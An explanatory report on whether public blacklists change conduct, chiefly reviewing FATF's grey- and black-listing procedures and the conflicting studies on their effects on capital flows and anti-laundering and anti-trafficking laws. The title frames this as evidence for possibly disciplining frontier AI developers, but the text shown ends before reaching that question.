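# Does public blacklisting change behaviour, and could it discipline AI developers?

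## What a public blacklist is and how its effects are measured

A public blacklist is a published list of countries or companies that some organisation judges to have broken its standards. Governments, international bodies and campaign groups publish them on subjects from money laundering to forced labour, hoping that exposure will change conduct they have no power to forbid. The listing body is the organisation that sets the criteria and decides who is added or removed. Some listing bodies also keep a grey list, a milder list for parties that have serious faults but have promised to correct them. Blacklisting now interests people who want to restrain frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, but its best-documented use is against illicit finance.

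Blacklists are easy to confuse with sanctions, scorecards, disclosure rules and certificates. A sanction is a legal restriction. American sanctions and a related Treasury measure impose prohibitions on Iranian and North Korean financial institutions, according to GRC Report's *FATF Shifts Risk Designations While High-Risk Jurisdictions Hold Steady* (2025), and an American bank that ignores them breaks the law. A scorecard grades everyone assessed, whether good or bad, as campaigners have done with AI companies. A disclosure rule requires parties to publish facts about themselves and leaves readers to judge them. For example, American factories must report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. A certificate is roughly the reverse of a blacklist, because it identifies those that passed. The Fairtrade mark on a packet of coffee identifies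 such a producer, but a producer without the mark may have failed or may never have applied.

### How FATF lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is a good model case because it cannot fine a country or seize its money, so any effect its lists have comes from how others react to them. Its 40 members decide by consensus whether to add a country to the grey list or remove it (FATF, 2025).

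The blacklisting process starts with a mutual evaluation, a peer review by experts from other countries. It takes more than a year and ends in a public report, according to FinIntegrity (2026). The assessors give separate grades for technical compliance (whether the necessary laws and institutions exist) and effectiveness (whether they work), and the blacklist is based on the resulting report.

Bad enough grades send a country to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group. The October 2024 edition of the procedures, by FATF (2024), sets out the thresholds for referral. A country qualifies if any one of these is true:

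- It has 15 or more ratings of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on technical compliance.
- It has such ratings on three or more of six key Recommendations, which cover matters such as making money laundering a crime and checking who a bank's customers are.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- Its effectiveness is low on six or more of the 11.

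A member government or regional body can also nominate a country based on direct knowledge, and a country faces review if it refuses to take part or to allow prompt publication of the results. FATF then gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion of broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits). Under a reform announced in October 2024, the least developed countries are exempt from priority review unless members agree that they pose a significant risk (FATF, 2024). FATF expected this change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the coming cycle. Studies of past listings cover older rules. In the previous round, the first threshold was 20 ratings and the size threshold was about $5 billion.

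A referred country first gets an observation period, usually 12 months and up to two years for the poorest countries, to fix its faults before it is publicly listed. If it has not fixed enough of them, a regional panel of reviewers, called a Joint Group, draws up an action plan in consultation with the government. FATF then asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan. Once the government has made that commitment and FATF's members have adopted the plan, FATF names the country on the grey list. The country then reports its progress to the Joint Group, normally at every second FATF meeting, of which there are three a year.

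FATF can put a government that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress, on what outsiders call the black list. FATF's own term is a "call for action". FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) asks other countries to apply enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and where their money comes from, and in the most serious cases to take countermeasures, such as refusing to let the country's banks open branches. Countries do not move automatically from the grey list to the black list. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021 and is still on the grey list, although every deadline in its plan has passed with work left to do.

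To get off the list, a country has to complete its plan and then satisfy a team of at least five reviewers, who normally spend two days there checking that the reforms are in place and likely to last. Monaco took two years and four months from commitment to removal, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took four years. A country can also complete its plan and stay listed. Syria made its commitment in February 2010 and remains listed, although FATF judged in June 2014 that it had completed its plan. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) explains that the security situation had kept the reviewers out.

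### Who is on the lists, and what FATF asks of banks

The grey list had 22 names in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which was based on a US Treasury notice. It added no jurisdictions, which leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. At the same meeting FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

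Three countries are on FATF's black list. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar.

When a country is grey-listed, FATF asks banks only to take the listing into account when they weigh risks. In the statement issued with the June list, FATF (2026) does not call for enhanced due diligence. It says its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers, and it asks governments to keep remittances and humanitarian money flowing.

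The EU and the UK both use FATF's lists for their own purposes (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025), and the EU's resulting list has legal force. The European Commission added Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to its register of high-risk countries on 7 December 2026, according to *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Banks, lawyers and accountants in the EU must now make extra checks on transactions involving those countries. A mild warning from FATF can therefore lead to a legal duty in the EU some months later, and a researcher who finds that money left Kuwait will have to work out whether the warning or the legal duty caused it.

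### Four ways a list might work

The most familiar way a blacklist takes effect is through market enforcement, in which banks, investors or customers withdraw from the listed party and cause it losses that the listing body does not impose itself. Part of these losses may be a reputational penalty, the loss a party suffers because others trust it less, beyond any fine or legal restriction. Part may arise because extra checks cost a bank money, and a small client in a listed country may not be worth the expense. FATF relies on market enforcement more openly than its grey-list statement suggests. Its general account of the process, *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, describes public warnings as pressure on countries that want to maintain their position in the global economy. Estimates of how much money leaves listed countries differ widely.

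A list may also work through disapproval. Officials from listed countries have to explain themselves to their foreign counterparts several times a year, and FATF names peer pressure among the aims of its procedures. Voters and opposition politicians can also use a listing, if they notice it. Disapproval can work without moving any money, so a study of capital flows could miss a real effect.

Blacklisting can also help governments learn what to do. A government that wants to stop money laundering may not know where to begin, and an action plan gives it fairly specific instructions. Kuwait's plan has three items, including ensuring that the official register of company owners is accurate. Lebanon's has ten. Experts from the region and elsewhere also advise on where to put limited resources. But a confidential report could teach the same lessons, so improvements that come purely from advice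 don't justify publishing a list. Publication would have to add something, perhaps by getting a finance minister to read the advice.

Finally, governments may act early to stay off the list. FATF states that both the prospect of public identification and identification itself encourage quick reform, and the observation period gives a country a chance to respond. Acting early to avoid being listed is an example of general deterrence, whereas specific deterrence is a change in the conduct of a party that was listed. A list could be worth having because it deters other countries, even if it fails with every country on it.

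### Money, laws and conduct

Studies of blacklists measure at least three outcomes, which readers often confuse. The first is whether capital, trade or bank lending falls after a listing. The second is whether the government passes the laws and sets up the agencies that the listing body wants. The third, presumably the one the public cares about, is whether conduct changes, which here means whether criminals launder less money.

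None of these guarantees the next. A country can lose investment and change nothing, or pass every law on the list without reducing money laundering, which is called cosmetic compliance. FATF grades effectiveness separately from technical compliance for this reason, but even its effectiveness criteria often don't track the laundering itself. Angola's plan, for example, calls for an increase in money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. More prosecutions could result from better policing or from more laundering, and nobody observes the total amount of laundering directly because launderers hide it.

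SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, reports that by October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. The page presents this 76 per cent success rate as proof that listing is effective. The rate counts reforms that FATF accepted, so it measures changes in law and institutions, and crime only indirectly. It also has no comparison group, and some of the 85 would have reformed anyway. Because a country stays under review until FATF is satisfied, the number of successes tends to rise over time whether or not listing helps. The 25 that FATF reviewed but never named are also hard to interpret. Some may have reformed in time to avoid exposure, which would be an example of the early-action route, and others may have been too small to get priority.

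### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A country goes on the grey list because its supervision is weak, and weak supervision tends to go with other problems, such as shaky banks or poor courts, that drive investors away even without a listing. Statisticians call this the selection problem. Politicised listing makes it worse. When a listing body decides whom to list, spare or remove based on power or alliances rather than its stated criteria, the dispute that put a country on the list may also be cutting its trade.

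A separate difficulty is the anticipation problem, in which investors react before a country is listed. Members adopted Kuwait's evaluation in June 2024, and FATF grey-listed the country 20 months later, in February 2026. The gap was 17 months for Papua New Guinea, 18 for Bosnia and Herzegovina and 19 for Iraq. Evaluation reports normally come out within a few months of adoption and the referral thresholds are public, so a bank's compliance staff could count the bad ratings and guess that a listing was coming. If investors leave at that point, little will change on the day of the listing.

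This invented example shows how both can mislead an analyst. Norland and Sudland are neighbours with similar economies, and a slump hits the region in year 2. The figures are foreign investment in billions of dollars.

| Year | Event | Norland | Sudland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Regional slump begins | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | Norland's bad evaluation comes out | 74 | 80 | −6 |
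| 4 | FATF grey-lists Norland | 64 | 70 | −6 |

Investment in Norland fell by 10 between year 3 and year 4, but it also fell by 10 in Sudland, which was on no list. The slump can therefore explain the whole drop, even though Norland's finance minister blames the list. Comparing the two countries over that year suggests that listing cost nothing. But if investors read the evaluation in year 3, saw that a listing would follow, and got out early, the list is costing Norland 6 a year. Both the minister's comparison and the comparison with Sudland miss this loss because they start from year 3, when investors had already begun to leave.

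We cannot tell from the table whether the list caused any of the 6. Investors may have left because the evaluation showed that Norland's banks were badly run, in which case they would have left even if FATF had never published a list. Sudland may also be a poor comparison. If its government saw what happened in neighbouring Norland and tightened its own rules, the list changed Sudland too, and comparing the two countries' reforms will understate the list's effect.

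### The designs that researchers use

A panel comparison with fixed effects extends the Norland calculation to many countries over many years. The researcher estimates an equation of the form

investment = country effect + year effect + β × listed + error,

where "listed" equals 1 in the years when a country is on the list and 0 otherwise. The country effect absorbs whatever is permanent about a place, such as its size or its legal tradition. The year effect absorbs whatever hits everyone at once, such as a global recession. What remains, β, is the average difference that goes with being listed. The method depends on the assumption that listed and unlisted countries would have moved in parallel if FATF had listed nobody, and a banking crisis that strikes only the country about to be listed breaks that assumption. Anticipation also spoils the baseline. For Norland and Sudland the method gives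 −4: the gap of −6 in year 4, less the average gap of −2 over the three earlier years. If the true effect is −6, the estimate misses a third of it, because year 3 counts as "before".

An event study lines countries up by the date of listing and estimates the gap separately for each period before and after. In the example, the researcher would see 0, 0, −6, −6, with the drop coming a year too soon. A gap that opens early is a warning, but it could mean either that investors foresaw the listing or that the country was already in decline. Financial economists run a faster version with share prices, comparing how a share moves in the few days around an announcement with how it would be expected to move given the wider market. This method measures only the effect of news that investors had not already priced in. If listing would cost a bank 10 per cent of its value and investors already put the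 chance of listing at 80 per cent, the shares fall by about 2 per cent on the day.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A country with 15 bad ratings qualifies for referral and a country with 14 may not, yet the two are probably similar in other ways, so a sharp difference in what happens to them afterwards is good evidence that crossing the threshold caused it. Crossing FATF's threshold only raises the chance of listing, because there are several routes to referral, a year of observation follows, and members make the final decision. Researchers therefore divide the difference in outcomes at the threshold by the difference in the chance of listing. If crossing raises that chance from 10 to 60 per cent, and investment is 3 units lower just past the threshold, the estimated effect of a listing is a drop of 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6 units. The design needs many cases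 near the cut-off, and with only about 200 countries in the world there may not be enough. It also fails if governments can negotiate the one rating that would put them over the threshold. The estimate applies only to borderline cases, not to a country like Iran that is far from the cut-off.

The last design uses machine learning to choose the control variables. A researcher may have hundreds of candidates, from interest rates and oil prices to measures of political stability, but too few listings to include them all. If the researcher chooses by hand, readers may suspect that they picked whichever set gave a striking result. A common alternative is an algorithm called the lasso, which penalises a model for every variable it uses and so drops those that predict little. The researcher runs it once to find what predicts investment and again to find what predicts listing, then controls for every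 variable that either run selected. This addresses the selection problem only for factors recorded in the data. If investors are leaving because they fear a coup, and no dataset records that risk, the estimate will wrongly attribute their departure to the listing.

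## Whether listing reduces the money flowing into a country

The political scientist Julia Morse gives the best-known account of market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She argues that an international organisation with no power to punish can still change policy by publishing assessments that markets use, provided that markets regard it as a credible judge of state policy and the countries it monitors are competing for capital. Each bank then learns from a listing that a country is risky, and gets a fair idea of how other banks will see it. Banks and investors move money elsewhere, so continuing to fail FATF's standards becomes more expensive. The country's own banks, short of foreign business, press the government for new laws.

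Morse also links listing to new laws against terrorist financing, but governments might pass such laws out of embarrassment or on good advice. The lost money distinguishes market enforcement from those explanations. The theory predicts little loss for a country that borrows almost nothing abroad.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) shows why extra checks can cost a bank more than a small client is worth. One British bank reported that enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account, which one bank holds with another to make payments abroad. Such an account normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. A bank also risks a fine if its checks miss something, and fines of this kind in the United States reached $15 billion in 2014. When banks close accounts for these reasons, the industry calls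 it de-risking.

### Four studies that find a loss

Morse tested the theory using quarterly Bank for International Settlements data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of how much banks lend each other across borders. Listing was associated with a fall of about 16 per cent. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary of the research by the law firm White & Case, gives the same figure. By comparison, the median country's bank liabilities fell by about 10 per cent between 2007 and 2009, during the worst financial crisis in decades. However, the 16 per cent estimate is based on only ten listed countries.

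Collin and colleagues used data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The data included monthly counts of payments between customers in every pair of connected countries from 2004 to mid-2014. After a country joined the grey list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10 per cent, while the number it sent showed no consistent change. Because these figures count payments rather than measure their value, a country could lose a tenth of its payments but much less than a tenth of its income from abroad if banks dropped mainly small customers. Collin and colleagues also found little sign of an effect on trade or other flows.

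Collin and colleagues found that payments were more likely to fall when they came from countries whose own money-laundering controls were weak. This fits badly with the de-risking explanation. If banks pull out because they fear strict regulators, payments from strictly regulated countries should fall most.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), from the International Monetary Fund, gives the largest estimate. Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of GDP around the time FATF grey-listed a country, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP. The study covered 2000 to 2017 and included 81 countries with sufficient data, mostly emerging and developing economies, of which 28 had been grey-listed. It compared the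 seven quarters centred on each listing with the same country's other quarters, and used the double lasso method to choose controls from 2,842 candidate variables.

Kida and Paetzold concede that 7.6 per cent seems large. By their comparison, three-quarters of emerging economies suffered a smaller quarterly drop during the global financial crisis. The estimate also grows as the window widens, from 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side of the listing to 8.2 per cent with four. Taken at face value, this means losses were heavier two or three quarters away from the listing than right beside it, which is odd if the listing caused them. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that the wider windows may include the effects of other problems in those countries, and that investors may have moved early or late.

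Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) try to address both problems in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. They combine balance-of-payments data for 2000 to 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of which were grey-listed at some point, with records from an interbank messaging system for 2010 to 2017. In their panel estimates, which average over the quarters around a listing, capital inflows fall by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of GDP and bank inflows by 1.8 to 2.1 per cent.

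The paper then estimates how much of this happens at the moment of publication, using a regression discontinuity with the listing date as the cut-off. This compares the same country just before and just after FATF names it, assuming its inflows would otherwise have continued smoothly. Bank inflows dropped by 1.25 per cent of GDP at that point, and capital inflows by 1.4 per cent. As a check, the paper repeats the exercise 500 times, giving each country a false listing date drawn from FATF's other announcement dates. The false dates produced jumps close to zero. A regular pattern in FATF's calendar is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but bad news specific to a country in the same quarter as its listing still could.

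Countries that came off the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the capital inflows they had lost on joining it. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that a bank that has closed a correspondent account must pay again to reopen it, and may not bother. The explanation is plausible, but the figure is much less certain than it looks, because the range reflects only the choice of model and leaves out sampling error. Inflows rose by 0.86 per cent of GDP on delisting, with a standard error of 0.39, so the true recovery could be anything from about a tenth of the loss to all of it.

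The paper's tables also contain some inconsistencies. For instance, the delisting estimate for bank outflows is nearly seven times its standard error, yet the paper describes it as statistically insignificant. The main result for inflows doesn't depend on that estimate, but the inconsistencies are a reason to treat the paper's finer distinctions with some caution.

### The same estimates in dollars

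Both the 7.6 per cent and the 2.3 per cent are shares of quarterly GDP, although White & Case quotes the 7.6 per cent simply as a share of GDP. If an economy produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies that it receives $1.9 billion less in each affected quarter. Applying the percentage to annual GDP would give $7.6 billion, which is four times too much for one quarter and would be right only if the loss continued at the same rate for a full year.

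The lower panel estimate from Lagarda and Verastegui, 2.3 per cent, comes to about $570 million a quarter for the same economy, or $2.3 billion if it lasted a year. Their paper also gives an annual version of this estimate, about 0.5 per cent of GDP, which would be $520 million. The annual figure is the quarterly loss multiplied by the share of GDP that countries produced while they were listed. It therefore averages in the years they spent off the list and doesn't measure the loss from a full year on it.

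The two papers use the same unit, so the gap between $1.9 billion and $570 million is a real disagreement. This is surprising because both start from IMF data on capital flows and use similar methods to pick controls. The later paper's lower figure is probably the better guide. That paper covers more listed countries and more recent years, and it removes effects common to all countries in each quarter, whereas the earlier paper does so only for each year.

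### A larger sample and no loss

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *The Limits of Enforcement in Global Financial Governance*, re-examined Morse's result and found that the analysis included only ten of the 47 countries FATF had listed during the period the data covered. Many of the listed countries did not publish figures for all the control variables, such as the interest-rate spread or the ratio of public debt to GDP, and the statistical software drops any quarter with a missing value. This reduced the sample from 3,288 country-quarters to 656.

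Case-Ruchala and Nance first reproduced Morse's result in the small sample, with a coefficient of −0.157 on a logarithmic scale, or a fall of about 14.5 per cent. They then removed the control variables but kept the same 656 observations, and the coefficient barely changed, to −0.148. Since the controls made so little difference, they could leave them out and bring back the countries that had dropped out of the sample. With 2,680 observations and all 47 listed countries, the fall shrank to between 2 and 3 per cent, and they could not distinguish it from zero. When they kept the controls and filled in the missing values with statistical estimates, the coefficient turned slightly positive.

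Case-Ruchala and Nance then used a newer method. When countries join a list at different times, the fixed-effects comparison partly compares newly listed countries with countries already on the list. If the effect of listing grows or fades with time, the estimate can be badly wrong. The newer method compares each group of countries listed at the same time with countries that FATF never listed, and then averages the results. They applied it to listings from 2010 to 2020, with data going back to 2000, and found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

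The full-sample regression is evidence against Morse's figure. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent, which excludes a general fall of 14 or 16 per cent. The newer method is much less informative. Its interval for quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, so it is compatible with no effect, with Morse's effect and with one twice as large. Few countries join the list in any one quarter, and the authors are reluctant to draw causal conclusions from groups that small. The method also treats a country as permanently listed once it joins, even if FATF later removes it.

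| Study | Outcome | Period | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, quarterly | 2010–2015 | Fall of about 16% |
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received, monthly | 2004–2014 | Fall of 7–10% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, quarterly | 2000–2017 | Fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows, quarterly | 2000–2024 (banks 2010–2017) | Fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
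| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment, World Bank aid | 2000–2020 | None distinguishable from zero |

### How banks use the lists

Case-Ruchala and Nance studied banks to find out why listing a country might not reduce the money flowing into it. They drew on earlier research and seven interviews, with a former regulator who had also worked at some of the world's largest financial institutions and with people at companies that help banks vet their customers.

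FATF's lists compete with many others. The United States, the EU, the UN and the Bank of England all have their own, and these often disagree. A compliance officer in an earlier study described an index of lists that ran to 35 pages with 12 lists on each, about 420 in all. FATF's lists are also crude compared with the profiles of individual people and firms that banks can buy from a vetting company. A bank that can find out who owns an account gains little from knowing that the account is in Panama. One database of these profiles covered more than five million people and firms and was updated daily. In a demonstration, an interviewee traced the business links between the exiled dictator of the Gambia and a particular house in Maryland.

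FATF's lists also seem to get little weight. Employees of the vetting companies said their algorithms did not rely heavily on the lists. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for vetting other banks. Nine of its 107 questions refer to FATF, but none is about the lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance also cite field experiments in which researchers posed as suspicious customers. Mentioning FATF's rules made no significant difference to the replies the researchers received.

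This evidence is useful but limited. Some of the interviewees sell client-level data, which gives them a reason to think a free list of countries has little value. One of their companies does include FATF's assessment in its country-risk score, so a bank that buys the score may respond to a listing without consulting the list. Lagarda and Verastegui describe the industry differently. They say many banks use automated systems that sort countries into risk categories, and that a new FATF statement moves a country into a category where software holds its payments for manual checks. They offer little direct evidence that banks work this way, although one would expect a sudden drop at the date of publication if they did. Records of why banks closed particular accounts would help settle this, but banks rarely share them.

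### The rational myth

Case-Ruchala and Nance still had to explain why governments fear the lists so much. One official told an earlier researcher that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated minds "like a gun to the head". Governments hire consultants to prepare for FATF's reviews, and banks in Thailand and the Philippines have lobbied for reform to avoid a listing. If listing does a country no harm, this effort looks irrational.

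Case-Ruchala and Nance explain governments' belief that markets respond to listing as a "rational myth", a term from sociology. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt procedures because they look rational and modern, and that people then assume the procedures work without checking. FATF's lists look rigorous, with trained assessors, a methodology of nearly 200 pages and numerical thresholds. Governments assume that markets must respond to such a process, so they pass laws to avoid a listing. Other governments see this and conclude that the danger must be real. Case-Ruchala and Nance compare this with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. On the research they cite, OPEC cannot set the world oil price, but importers and its own members often act as if it could.

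If the belief that listing reduces inflows is enough to move governments, a listing body can change policy even when no bank withdraws money. But FATF took decades to build that belief, with the backing of the United States and the EU, and a new listing body could not count on it. The belief might also fade if finance ministers read the research on listing's effect on inflows.

However, officials' fear of listing could also reflect a real penalty. A minister who expects the country to lose $570 million a quarter has good reason to hire consultants, even if that loss is smaller than the catastrophe newspapers describe. The countries with the most to lose also have the strongest reason to reform before FATF names them. If they do, the countries that end up on the list will tend to be those that listing hurts least, and a study of listed countries will find a small effect because the threat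 works. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that their design avoids this problem because banks, not governments, decide where the money goes. But governments still influence who gets listed, by reforming in time or failing to, so the problem remains.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define being listed. Kida and Paetzold, like Lagarda and Verastegui, look at a few quarters around a grey-listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance combine the grey and black lists and follow countries for years. In their data the median stay is three and a half years. Suppose inflows fall by 2.3 per cent of GDP for a year and then recover. Averaged over the whole stay, the loss would be less than 0.7 per cent of GDP, which is hard to detect in noisy data.

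Kida and Paetzold find that inflows fall sharply after listing and then recover. But Lagarda and Verastegui find that inflows jump when a country leaves the list, which would be hard to explain if they had already recovered. The two papers that find the clearest losses disagree about how long those losses last, so a short-lived dip can explain only some of the difference.

The studies also measure different things. Bank liabilities are a stock, the total outstanding at a given moment, while capital inflows are a flow. Suppose banks in the imaginary $100 billion economy owe $20 billion abroad. The panel estimate for bank inflows implies a loss of about $440 million a quarter, or some 2 per cent of that stock. At that rate, the stock would take nearly two years to fall by as much as Morse's estimate implies. A study of flows could therefore find a clear drop in the first quarter, when a study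 of stocks would still find almost no change.

Data frequency probably matters too. A drop that lasts two quarters may not show up in an annual total, and several older studies that found little or no effect used annual data. One of them, which covered 126 countries, found no consistent effect on overall bank flows. But data frequency can't explain all the null results, because Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no effect on bank liabilities in quarterly data.

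Investors who leave early, like those in the Norland example, would also make the effect look smaller than it is. Lagarda and Verastegui tested this by moving the cut-off from official publication to the first public announcement. The estimated drop in bank inflows grew from 1.25 to 1.55 per cent of GDP, and the drop in capital inflows from 1.43 to 1.60. Measuring from publication therefore misses about a tenth to a fifth of the effect. Investors may have left even earlier, when the bad evaluation came out, but Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant decline in the years before a listing.

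The choice of countries may be the most important difference. Morse's theory applies to countries that compete for capital, and the ten left in her sample had fairly complete economic statistics, as countries that court foreign investors usually do. The 47 in the larger sample include Cuba, Sudan, Syria and Turkmenistan, where foreign banks had little business to withdraw. As the theory predicts, Lagarda and Verastegui find that capital inflows fell by about 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. The gap was smaller between financially open countries, where inflows fell by 2.5 per cent, and closed ones, where they fell by 1.9 per cent. Since closed countries also lost inflows, exposure seems to affect the size of the loss rather than whether it occurs.

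There is some evidence that listing can even attract money. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite studies in which flows to some listed jurisdictions rose, perhaps because people looking for lax controls used the list to find them. If listing increases flows to some countries and reduces flows to others, the average effect could be close to zero even though individual countries are affected.

### Share prices and the EU tax list

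The stock market provides a different kind of evidence. In December 2017 the EU published its first list of tax havens that it judged uncooperative. In *Name and Shame?*, an event study, Rusina (2020) found that the share prices of companies with subsidiaries in the listed havens fell when the list came out. Because share prices move within days, a slump or a coup is less likely to distort this result.

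However, the losses fell on shareholders of multinational companies, who may have expected higher tax bills or angry customers, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't mean that money left the haven. The study supports the general idea that investors read such lists and act on them, but it offers little evidence on whether a government on FATF's grey list will find it harder to borrow.

### Which reading the evidence favours

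Grey-listing probably reduces the money flowing into emerging economies that depend on foreign finance, by roughly 1 to 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing. The best evidence is that the drop appears at the date of publication and not at false dates. Collin and colleagues also found the same pattern at the moment of payment, with less money coming in and no consistent change in what went out. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated sources, because both studies rely partly on messages between banks.

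Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that the evidence doesn't support a heavy penalty on every listed country, and Morse's 16 per cent should not be quoted as the general effect. But their data don't establish their stronger claim that the penalty is a myth. Their tests could miss a loss of 2 per cent of quarterly GDP, which would be large enough to worry a finance minister. Belief in a heavy penalty may still account for part of the lists' power, because officials seem to fear a loss much larger than 2 per cent.

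Even a well-measured loss of inflows would not show that criminals laundered less money. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that they cannot separate lawful payments from criminal ones in their data, and that much of the loss must have fallen on lawful business. Some of the money may also have moved to channels the data do not cover, such as informal transfer systems and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency like the dollar). Kida and Paetzold looked for such diversion in the unexplained residual of the balance of payments, which grew slightly at the time of listing, but not by enough to account for most of the drop.

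*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, studies FATF's evaluations rather than its lists and comes closer to measuring crime. It relies on FATF evaluating countries at different times. Evaluations increased the number of money-laundering cases that authorities detected by 37 per cent, but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking, crimes that produce money to launder. Trade between countries fell by 4 per cent, mainly in goods that launderers often use to disguise payments. Some laundering may have stopped, or it may only have moved. Foreign direct investment rose by 8 per cent, so stricter controls may attract investors even if a public warning about weak controls drives them away.

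## Whether listed countries change their laws and practices

A listing may change a country's laws even if it doesn't cost the country money. Blacklists appear to have their largest effects on legislation, and these effects are fairly easy to study because laws are written down and dated.

### Laws against terrorist financing

Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that fewer than ten countries had laws against financing terrorism in 2001. Governments passed many more after the attacks of 11 September that year, but these laws often had big gaps. In 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010. By about 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws, and nearly every country has one now.

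In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse concludes that listing significantly increased the number of countries with these laws. The totals suggest that being listed was not the only cause. More than 80 countries adopted a strong law between 2009 and 2015, but FATF listed only 47 during the years Morse studied, by Case-Ruchala and Nance's count. Even if all 47 passed a law, more than 30 unlisted countries did too. Some of those probably acted to stay off the list, which would be general deterrence. Others may have copied their neighbours or wanted to be able to prosecute people who pay for terrorism.

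In Morse's case studies, the banks that press for reform sometimes first have to explain the danger to senior politicians who have never heard of FATF. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by migrant workers also pressed for reform. Foreign banks' lending to Philippine banks changed little when FATF put the country on the grey list, but fell sharply after FATF threatened a harsher listing.

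FATF threatened to suspend Turkey's membership unless the country changed its law. Turkey's reform is therefore weaker evidence that listing changes laws, because most listing bodies have no membership to take away.

### The US report on human trafficking

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual *Trafficking in Persons Report*, which grades what governments do to stop the trade in people for sex or labour. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. The watch list and Tier 3 work much like a grey list and a blacklist. When the report began, fewer than 10 per cent of countries had made human trafficking a crime. Roughly a decade later about 70 per cent had, as Kelley and Simmons report in *Politics by Number* (2015).

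Kelley and Simmons used data for 2000 to 2011 to test whether the grades were related to this. Their main models cover 160 countries, of which 107 criminalised trafficking during the period. They counted a country only if its law covered both sexual and labour exploitation of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. They then estimated a Cox model, which calculates how much a given factor multiplies the chance that a country without such a law will pass one in the next year.

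Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 3 per cent chance of passing a law each year, its chance over ten years would be about 26 per cent. If inclusion made the annual chance 3.6 times as high, the ten-year chance would be about 68 per cent.

The grade mattered as well:

| Grade in the previous year | Chance of criminalising, compared with a country not in the report |
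|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The jump between Tier 2 and the watch list is statistically significant, which suggests that governments react to falling below a visible threshold. The timing of new laws supports this. A country's first fall to the watch list or below had no clear effect in the following year, but by the third year it had doubled the annual chance of a new law. A ministry would probably need about that long to draft a criminal law and get it through a legislature. If the State Department had been demoting countries that were about to legislate anyway, the laws should have come sooner.

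Tier 1 countries were quicker to legislate than Tier 2 countries, which embarrassment alone would not explain. Kelley and Simmons suggest that governments with the top grade wanted to keep it. The State Department may also have given Tier 1 to governments that already took trafficking seriously and would have passed a law anyway.

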